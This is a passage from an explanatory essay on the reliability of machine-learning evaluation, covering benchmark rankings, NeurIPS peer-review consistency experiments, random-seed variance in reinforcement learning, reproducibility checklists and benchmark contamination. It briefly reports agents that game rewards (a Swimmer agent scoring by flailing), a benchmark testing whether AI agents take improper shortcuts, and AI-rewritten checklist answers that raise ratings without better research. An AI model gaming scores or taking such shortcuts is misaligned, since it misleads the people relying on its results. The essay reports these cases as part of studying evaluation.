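A stricter statistical analysis found signs of overfitting, especially among the top 10% of submissions, but the effect was usually less than one percentage point. An effect that small can change who wins a close contest, but it doesn't change which methods work well.

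Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on test-set reuse make results more reliable. Their data can't really settle the question, because Kaggle limits submissions and also decides the winner on hidden data, which gives contestants a good reason not to tune their models to the public score. Results might be less reliable on a leaderboard without either safeguard. The ImageNet results are better evidence, since researchers could use the validation set freely.

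### Rankings rather than scores

Hardt, who also co-wrote the Kaggle study, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because people broke the rules of statistics and the method worked anyway. Hardt argues that benchmarks mainly produce rankings of models, which carry over to new data much better than scores do. The strongest example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible, except in size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

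The finding has limits even for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues tested more than 60 models whose original accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, so most pairs were far enough apart that their order was unlikely to change. Near the top, NASNet moved from fourth place to first on the new test set. Unlike a ten-point lead, a lead of 0.4 points on ImageNet was not good evidence of a better model.

Hardt thinks rankings have become less reliable with language models, partly because nobody outside a company knows what its model trained on. One model may rank higher only because its training data included more material like the test, even if no test questions leaked. Hardt recommends training every model on the same task-specific data just before testing, so that all are equally prepared. Many rankings also now combine scores from dozens of tasks, and adding a weak model to such a benchmark can change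 the order of the top models, much as adding a third algorithm can change the result of a Nemenyi test.

Recent evidence is mixed. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranked 25 entries on public tasks and again on hidden ones, and an encouraging 280 or so of the 300 pairs came out in the same order. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific requests, three language models graded the work of nine models and put them in nearly the same order, but disagreed about the grades. Two of the judges gave two models an average above 8, the rubric's mark for good work, while the third gave none an average that high. The judges could also share a bias, in which case their agreement would prove little.

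Rankings are less consistent between benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same skill. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared two leaderboards for AI systems that make software run faster. Eight systems appeared on both, and the leaderboards ordered 9 of the 28 pairs differently. One system's rank differed by five places. The benchmarks' different scoring rules explained only part of the disagreement.

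How a tester words the questions can affect how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings with those of HELM, a large set of language-model evaluations from Stanford. On four benchmarks where models had to write out answers in an exact format, the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples. On ten other benchmarks, it was 0.74. The comparison covered just three models, so both figures are very uncertain.

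Hardt's conclusion therefore holds best when a new test closely resembles the old one and the models' scores are far apart. Neither condition is safe to assume for today's leading language models. Some researchers have proposed that people keep updating test sets with examples that current models get wrong. But Hardt's group has proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds of updates, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

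### Does ImageNet measure vision?

Even a reliable ImageNet ranking shows only how well models do at one task, naming the object in a photograph, but many people treated it as much more. ImageNet's creators had described the dataset as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and others cited rising scores as evidence of progress towards general-purpose AI.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares ImageNet, when treated as a test of general vision, to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to contain everything in the world. Grover, who visits it, finds rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads to the outside world. ImageNet is similarly uneven, with more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 categories. Raji and colleagues argue that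 if it were a test of general vision, its builders would have chosen the tasks systematically, based on a theory of what vision involves. They think such benchmarks instead collect whatever is easy to obtain.

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful but object to the claims people make from the scores. DARPA's contests tested specific practical tasks, such as transcribing speech, so anyone could ask whether the test resembled the job. That comparison isn't possible for a test of "visual understanding" until someone defines the term.

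They go further and argue that no dataset could measure a general ability. That is harder to accept, because a test can predict performance beyond the limited sample it contains. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on other image classification datasets too, once researchers retrain them on the new data. This supports a claim about classifying images in general. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model understands what is happening in a scene, and no evidence about general intelligence.

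Researchers also often use datasets for tasks they were not designed for. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied dataset use between 2015 and 2020 in Papers With Code, a large online catalogue of machine-learning papers. In more than half of the research communities they examined, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved data made for another task. In computer vision the figure was 71.9%, while in language research it was much lower. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used a dataset created for that purpose.

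The same few datasets also took up a growing share of research. Koch and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally and 1 if it uses only one. By 2020 the median was 0.60, and they estimate an increase of 0.11 over five years, after allowing for the size and age of each community. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. These institutions included wealthy universities and technology companies. Koch and colleagues worry that such institutions can influence which questions the whole field studies, but they did not test whether this had happened.

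Koch and colleagues also give good reasons for sharing a few datasets. As in speech research, sharing makes results comparable and spares small laboratories the cost of making their own data. A benchmark needs heavy use before researchers can learn whether it works. Recht and colleagues could check ten years of progress on ImageNet only because so many people had tested their models on it. Making more datasets would not solve the problem, since most communities were already creating plenty that few people used.

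Models are harder to compare when developers choose which results to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, observe that claims about the state of the art have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where developers highlight selected benchmarks. A company competing on ImageNet in 2015 had to report the same measure of error as its rivals, but one announcing a language model today can leave out the tests on which the model did badly.

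## NeurIPS 2014 and 2021: the same papers before two committees

Companies can publish benchmark scores on their own blogs, but academic researchers usually submit theirs to a conference. In machine learning, conferences count for more than journals because they review papers faster and bring them more readers. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, tested how reliable this review was by sending a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A larger experiment in 2021 had almost the same result.

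### How a conference chooses papers

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the process at NeurIPS in 2021, which took four months:

1. Authors submit papers without their names.
2. Usually three or four reviewers read each paper and score it from 1 to 10. A 5 means just below the acceptance threshold, and a 6 just above it.
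3. The authors have a week to reply, and then the reviewers discuss the paper.
4. An area chair, who oversees a group of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.
5. Senior area chairs compare recommendations across area chairs, and the programme chairs settle the final list.

The acceptance rate at NeurIPS hardly changes from year to year. In 2014 the conference accepted 414 of 1,678 submissions (24.7%), according to Lawrence's *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*. The rate was 25.6% in 2021 and 24.5% in 2025, when there were 21,575 submissions. The program chairs deny in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that lack of space at the venue played much of a role. But with a rate this stable, a paper in effect competes against the other submissions, and a sound paper can be rejected.

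Reviewers judge originality, clarity and significance as well as soundness, but many people take acceptance as a sign that a paper's claims are true. Price (2014) observes in *the nips experiment* that researchers blame chance for their rejections but take acceptances as confirmation that their papers are good. Acceptance also matters greatly for their careers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) add in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that a flawed paper keeps the authority of peer review even after someone refutes it in a blog post, because the post has not been peer reviewed.

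### The 2014 experiment

The programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split their reviewers and area chairs into two independent committees for the experiment. Both committees reviewed 166 of the same papers without knowing which ones were shared. They reached different decisions on 43 of these, or 25.9%.

If each committee had accepted a share p of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2p(1 − p) of them, or 37.5% at an acceptance rate of 25%. The real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

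A disagreement rate of 26% sounds tolerable, partly because most papers are rejections and the committees could easily agree on many of those. Price worked out what it meant for the accepted papers. Let d be the share of papers on which the committees disagree. If both accept equally many papers, half of the disagreements are papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. These make up d/2 of all papers, and the first committee accepted a share p, so the probability that the second committee rejects a paper the first accepted is

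(d/2)/p = d/(2p)

With d = 0.26 and p = 0.225, this probability is about 58%. The computer scientist John Langford, writing for Communications of the ACM, called it "arbitrariness" and put it at roughly 60%. If the committees had chosen at random, each would have rejected 77.5% of the papers the other accepted.

The figure is somewhat too high. Price used the committees' target acceptance rate of 22.5%, but Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees accepted a larger share of the duplicated papers. Together, the two committees made 332 decisions, of which 87 (26%) were acceptances. In 43 of those 87 cases (49%), the other committee rejected the paper. A second review would therefore have changed about half of the accepted list, but the data don't support the stronger claim that it would have changed most of it.

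### Did growth make review more arbitrary?

In 2021 NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and many researchers complained that review had become noisier. That year's programme chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, repeated the experiment on a larger scale.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Different decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
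| Different decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The comparison showed no sign that the conference's growth had made decisions more arbitrary. But the 2014 sample was small, and the 95% interval for the change in the disagreement rate runs from about −10 to +4 percentage points, so a modest change in either direction is possible.

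The 2021 disagreement rate also depends on how one counts withdrawals. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the analysis counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, and the figure for accepted papers stays the same. Another complication is that authors knew they had two sets of reviews, and some replied only to the more favourable one.

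Nobody has repeated the experiment since 2021, and submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between then and 2025. The 2025 chairs think scale adds noise. They had to recruit more first-time area chairs and did not always have enough experts on new topics.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. Between 2017 and 2025 ICLR's submissions grew about 24-fold, but the estimated disagreement stayed between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend. This is weaker evidence than an experiment. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS results, it predicted 21.9% disagreement instead of the actual 26.6%, so it makes review look more consistent than it is. A growing share of authors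 also withdrew their papers before a decision, which makes the years hard to compare.

### Lottery or filter?

Price showed that very different kinds of committee could produce the 2014 result. In one model, reviewers reliably reject the worse half of the submissions and toss a coin for the rest. Each committee then accepts 25% of papers, the two disagree on 25%, and each rejects half of the papers the other accepts, which is very close to what happened in both years. In another model, reviewers recognise an outstanding 7% of papers and choose at random among the other 93%, so they don't filter out weak papers at all. We cannot determine from the disagreement rate alone which model is right.

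The 2021 results fit the first model better. Committees recommended some papers for a talk or a "spotlight", which rank above an ordinary poster. If some papers were clearly outstanding, the second committee should at least have accepted most of these. It rejected 26 of 54 (48%), close to the 51% it rejected among posters. The numbers are small, and Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the choice of highlights also depends on how many people a topic interests. They conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

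One committee's decision still partly predicts the other's. A paper's chance of acceptance by the second committee was about 49% if the first had accepted it and 15% if the first had rejected it.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had received. The correlation was 0.05, practically zero, for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

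The evidence for that conclusion is fairly thin. A correlation of 0.22 is weak, and the accepted papers all had high scores, which leaves less variation in scores to correlate with citations. Citations also measure attention more than soundness. But the result is consistent with a process that screens out weak papers and chooses almost at random among the rest.

Some of the disagreement seems unavoidable. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in scores to reviewers' subjective opinions. In a 2021 survey, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the responses, the chair described the paper as a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did the chair think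 the other committee was right. The responses covered fewer than half of the disputed papers. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if cases where a chair had marked the decision as one that could go either way are counted as agreement.

Some disagreements are harder to excuse because one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The chairs had planned to accept any paper that either committee approved, unless it had a fatal flaw, and they rejected four papers for such flaws. That is only 1% of the 401 acceptances, but that count leaves out every flaw that both committees missed, and only one committee reviews most papers.

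### What reviewers reward

Even perfect agreement would not prove that committees choose well, because they could share a bias. Price gives the example of a bias toward famous authors. Hiding authors' names probably makes committees agree less often, but it is still an improvement.

Reviewers may also overvalue state-of-the-art scores. They can see at a glance whether a new method has the best number in a table, while judging an explanation takes longer. On the 2014 review form, the organisers asked whether a paper advanced "the state of the art". The demand for such scores has also discouraged people from checking each other's work. In *MLRC 2026*, a NeurIPS announcement about studies that repeat published experiments, the organisers concede that the field does not readily reward such studies, since they neither beat state-of-the-art numbers nor propose new models. Schaeffer and colleagues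 think that pressure to quickly publish benchmark records leads some researchers to cut corners.

This evidence consists of official forms and researchers' testimony. Neither experiment measured how much a record score improves a paper's chances, so the size of the effect is unknown.

NeurIPS has broadened its official criteria. In its 2026 reviewing guidelines, it asks whether a paper advances "understanding/knowledge", where it once asked about the state of the art. New insight into an existing method can count as original, and a theoretical paper doesn't have to outperform the best systems or include experiments. Reviewers must still consider whether a paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work, and they might not change their habits just because the wording has changed.

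### Open reviews, ratings and penalties

Besides author checklists and rules about reviews written with language models, conferences have tried several ways to improve review. ICLR publishes its reviews on the website OpenReview and lets anyone comment on a submission. Publishing the reviews lets outsiders such as Huang measure the noise in them, but doesn't remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that public comments have little influence. Schaeffer had argued in one that an ICLR 2025 submission suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair rejected the paper, but the conference overruled the chair and gave the paper a spotlight. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that such stories probably have another side.

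Other proposals aim to make reviewers more careful. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) recommends that authors rate the reviews they receive, with safeguards against retaliation, and that good reviewers earn credentials they can use in their careers. In 2025, NeurIPS introduced penalties that let its chairs withhold reviews from authors who were late with their own reviewing. The chairs also rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

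These measures may reduce careless reviewing, but conscientious people would still disagree about borderline papers. Ratings by authors could also make reviewers too lenient. The 2025 chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private.

Two conferences changed their review procedures in 2026. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a pilot in which area chairs wrote an initial assessment before authors replied to the reviews. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, added an option to revise and resubmit a paper.

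### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that any reform of reviewing can prevent most errors, because reviewers have a few weeks and finding and proving a deep flaw often takes much longer. They would leave peer review largely as it is and add a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish reviewed criticism of earlier papers.

One of their examples is a privacy paper that won an award at ICML in 2022. Critics replied that its method gave no better privacy than a naive alternative, and that one of its proofs assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to prove. Such replies often reach few readers. A critique published in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper it criticizes.

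They chose the word "critiques" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. Several prominent papers predicted that generative models would rapidly get worse as they trained on the output of earlier models. This happens if each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but in later studies that mixed real and generated data, the models deteriorated little or not at all. Some of the people behind the proposal worked on those later studies, so they are describing disputes they took part in.

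Under the proposal, the conference would link each critique to the original paper and give its authors a role in the review. Critiques would have to concern important claims, and reviewers would reject quibbles and personal attacks.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer three objections:

- *Conferences already accept critical papers.* They reply that such papers have a harder time, because reviewers are often indifferent to the work under criticism and are occasionally connected with it.
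- *The track would attract petty or hostile submissions.* They would rely on the review criteria and a right of reply.
- *Refutations can be wrong too.* They mention critics who attacked a method for making models robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Their remedy is strict review, perhaps with several rounds of discussion.

The most serious problem seems to be that refutations could also be wrong, since the same kind of committee would judge them. If a second committee would reject half of the accepted papers, acceptance is no better evidence for a refutation than it was for the original paper. The track's main benefit would be to help readers find and compare both arguments.

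NeurIPS published the proposal among its 2025 position papers and adopted two narrower measures for 2026. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors label a main-track submission "Negative Results". The result must contradict a popular belief and rest on deeper analysis than a failed experiment.

The other measure is an official track for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers have tested published results since 2018. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. An entry must concern papers published since 2025 and must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which accepts submissions all year, so its reviewers are less tied to a conference deadline. Authors present their work at NeurIPS, but it does not appear in the conference proceedings. Neither announcement provides for a link from the original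 paper to the criticism, so someone who finds only the original may never learn that it failed a later test.

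## Deep reinforcement learning: random seeds and the reproducibility checklist

Repeating a published experiment in deep reinforcement learning can give a very different result, even with the original code and settings. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect as much reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The random seed determines the network's starting weights and which actions the agent tries at random. An image classifier trains on the same photographs whatever its seed, but an agent's actions affect the data it learns from next, so a lucky early discovery can shape the rest of the run.

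### One algorithm that looks like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the TRPO algorithm, changing only the random seed. They split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves, which plot reward against training time, were so far apart that a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. A reader who saw them in a paper would have assumed they came from two different algorithms.

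The p-value overstates how unusual this was. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so a random split is the most lopsided one about 0.8% of the time. The experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

Many published comparisons used no more than five runs. Of seven earlier papers that Henderson and colleagues list, most reported between three and nine runs. Two reported only their best runs, such as the top five or the top two. This selective reporting favours erratic methods, whose best runs are further above their average.

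Different versions of the code mattered even more. These are the average rewards for TRPO in three public versions, with the same size of network and five runs each:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper (a one-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, 2015 | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab, 2016 | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines, 2017 | 205 | 2,828 |

The TRPO implementation that did worst on HalfCheetah did best on Hopper. Researchers could therefore make a new method look much better or worse against TRPO by their choice of implementation, probably without knowing it. The comparison also depended on the task, since a rival algorithm, DDPG, scored four times as much as TRPO on HalfCheetah but only about half as much on Hopper. On a third task, Swimmer, an agent could earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing, so a rising score did not prove that it had learned to swim.

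Henderson and colleagues urged researchers to publish their code and all their settings, run many seeds and test for significance. They did not recommend a particular number of seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) addressed that question, but the answer depends on the task. *CRAX* (2026), which presents a fast simulator for testing safe reinforcement learning, trained each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval was typically plus or minus 90% of the average score. With three seeds it was plus or minus 40%, and with five, 22%. The hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% with 20 seeds, because the agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to have similar scores.

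### Atari scores from a few runs

Running more seeds takes a lot of computing time. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari video games can take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. Some researchers therefore turned to Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only two or three hours of play per game. Most papers on it used three or five runs. They rescaled each game's score so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, averaged the runs for each game, and reported the median across games.

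Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each. For each algorithm, they drew random sets of as many runs as the original paper had used and recalculated the median score, 100,000 times in all. The medians varied widely, and some published medians were far too high or too low. The published scores put the algorithm OTR ahead of DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. A reliable median would need 50 to 100 runs, which few research groups can afford.

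Medians from a few runs are also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median from five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median from 100 runs. That difference is more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival algorithm.

Some reported gains came from a change in the scoring rule. The paper on CURL, another of the five, reported the best score during training, whereas the usual practice was to report the final score. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it scored far higher than CURL.

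"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" reports similar problems on other benchmarks. For Procgen, a set of 16 games, it calculates the chance that a new method would beat an older one on a randomly chosen game. That chance was between 50% and 70% for several claimed improvements, and only 40% to 50% for one.

### The interquartile mean, worked through

Agarwal and colleagues proposed tools that work with fewer runs. One is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all the scores. Suppose an agent plays three games, with four runs on each:

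| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

The average of all 12 scores is 0.87, but a single run on game C contributes more than half of the total. To get the interquartile mean, we sort the 12 scores, discard the lowest three and the highest three, and average the rest:

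(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8)/6 = 0.47

If the lucky run had scored 1.2 instead of 5.4, the ordinary average would have fallen to 0.52, while the interquartile mean would not have changed. The median of the three game averages, 0.5, is also stable, but it discards too much of the data. If every run on game A had scored zero, the median would still be 0.5, but the interquartile mean would fall to 0.43.

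Agarwal and colleagues also recommended publishing an interval with every such score, calculated with the stratified bootstrap. For each game, a computer draws four runs at random from the original four, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the interquartile mean. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their tests, the intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.

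The third tool, a performance profile, is a curve that shows the share of runs that scored above each level. In the example, 11 of the 12 runs scored above 0, five scored above 0.5, and two did better than a human.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" advised against significance tests, which Henderson and colleagues had recommended, because people reduce the results to a yes or a no. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award and was released with free software for the calculations it recommended.

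The interval around the interquartile mean is now one of the most popular ways to report uncertainty in the field, but readers can mistake it for the spread between runs. The interval shrinks as researchers add runs, even if the runs vary as much as before. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated robot tasks. When the task was to swing up a pendulum, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed. The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the runs, so it would leave out most of these failures. This may not matter to someone comparing algorithms, but it does to someone who plans to train one robot and use it. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend also reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

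### The NeurIPS reproducibility programme

In 2019 NeurIPS started a programme to make published results easier to check. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes its three parts: a policy on sharing code, a challenge to reproduce accepted papers, and a checklist for authors. Joelle Pineau also co-wrote the paper with Henderson.

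Under the policy, the conference expected but did not require code with accepted papers that reported experiments with a new algorithm. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The policy may not explain the whole increase, since sharing was already becoming more common. At ICML, which encouraged authors to submit code that year, the figure was 67%. Reviewers reported that authors had provided code in 5,298 cases, that they had looked at it in 2,255, and that they had found it useful in 1,315.

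For the challenge, volunteers from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 papers. Many were students doing a course project. NeurIPS reviewers assessed 84 of the volunteers' reports. Pineau and colleagues did not calculate a success rate because they thought most of the findings were too complicated for a single score.

Authors had to fill in the checklist when they submitted a paper and again if the conference accepted it. For 36% of submissions, they marked error bars as "not applicable", which is surprising because 89% said they had described how they ran their experiments. About a third of reviewers said the answers helped them evaluate the paper. Pineau and colleagues wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the quality of papers.

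Sharing code solves only part of the problem that Henderson and colleagues found. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reproducibility, where another team gets the same results with the original code and data, from replicability, where it gets compatible results with different code or data. Agarwal and colleagues rejected proposals to fix the random seeds because doing so would not show whether an algorithm works with other seeds.

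### Do authors fill in the checklist by rote?

By 2024, NeurIPS authors had to append a checklist of 15 questions to their papers. They had to justify each answer, which could be "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

There is some evidence that checklists improve reporting. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to a similar checklist that language research conferences introduced in 2020. After its introduction, more papers reported their settings and summary statistics. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. This may only mean that careful authors write better papers, but it gives all authors a reason to answer "yes". Even so, only 46% said they would release their code.

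Answers to the checklist are not always reliable. At NeurIPS in 2019, authors said they had provided code with about 40% of initial submissions, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. Some reviewers may have missed the code.

In 2024, NeurIPS authors could use an assistant based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to compare their checklist answers with their papers before submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports on 234 submissions to the assistant. In each one, it flagged between eight and 13 of the 15 answers as needing improvement. About 70% of the 63 authors who completed the surveys found the assistant useful, and about 70% planned to make changes. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict.

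Most of the observable changes were to the checklist. Authors submitted 40 papers twice and changed at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer about error bars from "no" to "yes". In the survey, 14 authors said they would improve their justifications, while six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. These authors were volunteers, so others may care even less about the checklist.

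Goldberg and colleagues also showed that authors could get better ratings without improving the research, by having an AI rewrite their justifications. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that such an assistant can check whether a paper claims to report error bars, but not whether those error bars come from real runs. Someone who invented the results could easily fill in the form.

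A stricter approach is to run the code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a system in which authors list what their code should reproduce for each figure and table. An AI agent runs the code where feasible, compares the output with the paper, and asks the authors to explain or fix any problems. This could catch false checklist answers about code, but not results that depend on a lucky choice of random seed.

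### The same problem in reasoning models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Many researchers then tried to improve smaller models with reinforcement learning, typically by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They often tested these models on the AIME mathematics exam. The 2024 edition has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

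*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine reasoning models 20 times each. The seed affected only how a trained model chose its words, so the tests required no retraining. Scores for the same model had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the smallest exams. One model's AIME score also varied by up to eight points across five computing clusters, and switching between two evaluation programs changed another model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

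They then retested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten tests for each AIME score. These are some of the models that researchers had trained from a small version of R1:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

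Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, despite reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks.

Other gains looked large because the starting model was weak. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 64.3% to 79.4%. But the model's developers had already released a version trained to follow instructions, which scored 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that instruction training generally remained better, although the reinforcement-learning model beat the instruction-trained version on two of the six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 by 12 points.

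They recommend testing each model at least ten times on small benchmarks. This averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the variation from which 30 problems are on the exam. By the formula in the first section, a single test of R1-Distill has a standard error of about eight points, and unlimited repeats would reduce it only to about seven. Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of the remaining error, but a difference in scores between the 2024 and 2025 exams is still weak evidence of overfitting.

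All these models were small, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning fails in general. Training on worked solutions from larger models produced clear gains that carried over to the 2025 exam.

### What papers reported in 2026

A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tells students to run several seeds and warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". Recent papers on language models suggest that three training runs are common, though far from universal. *Residual Advantage* (2026) averages results over eight answers per problem and three training seeds, and notes that its standard deviation is not a confidence interval. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) averages results over five seeds but leaves standard deviations and significance tests for later.

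Three runs can be enough to show a gain if it is large and consistent. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares a new method with an established one on three seeds, and the new method scores 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points higher. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain is 1.64 to 4.65 points.

Training seeds affect some models more than others. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, and across three seeds the standard deviation of scores was at most about half a point for a 32-billion-parameter model and up to one point for a 7-billion-parameter model. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, without reinforcement learning, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training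 method that the paper tested. Researchers therefore can't assume that a large model's results are stable after training it only once.

Some researchers still train each version only once. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) answers "No" to the question about error bars in its NeurIPS-style checklist. It gives two reasons, the cost of repeated training and the similarity of its evaluation to that of earlier influential papers. The first reason is hard to dispute, and the disclosure is useful to readers. The second resembles the reason translation researchers gave for using BLEU.

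## GSM8K and FrontierMath: leaked questions and private question sets

Averaging a language model's score over many seeds makes it more precise, but doesn't correct for questions the model saw during training. ImageNet researchers reused one test set for years, but their classifiers mostly learned from separate photographs. A language model learns from trillions of words, many of them from the web, where copies of almost any published test may appear. Researchers either look for leaked questions afterwards or write new ones and keep them secret.

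### How questions get into the training data

In the simplest case, people repost a benchmark's questions and answers in code repositories, papers and blog posts, and a program that collects web text for training picks them up. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take improper shortcuts, mentions two less obvious ways for questions to leak. Someone may reword the questions, so that a search for the original text finds nothing. Someone may also build a training dataset from a benchmark, and developers may use it without knowing where it came from.

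Developers also train models for tests without seeing the questions, for example by generating thousands of similar problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing", and uses "benchleaking" for cases in which the test's own examples enter the training data. Memorising an answer helps a model with only that question, whereas practising on similar problems may teach it something useful.

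### How researchers look for contamination

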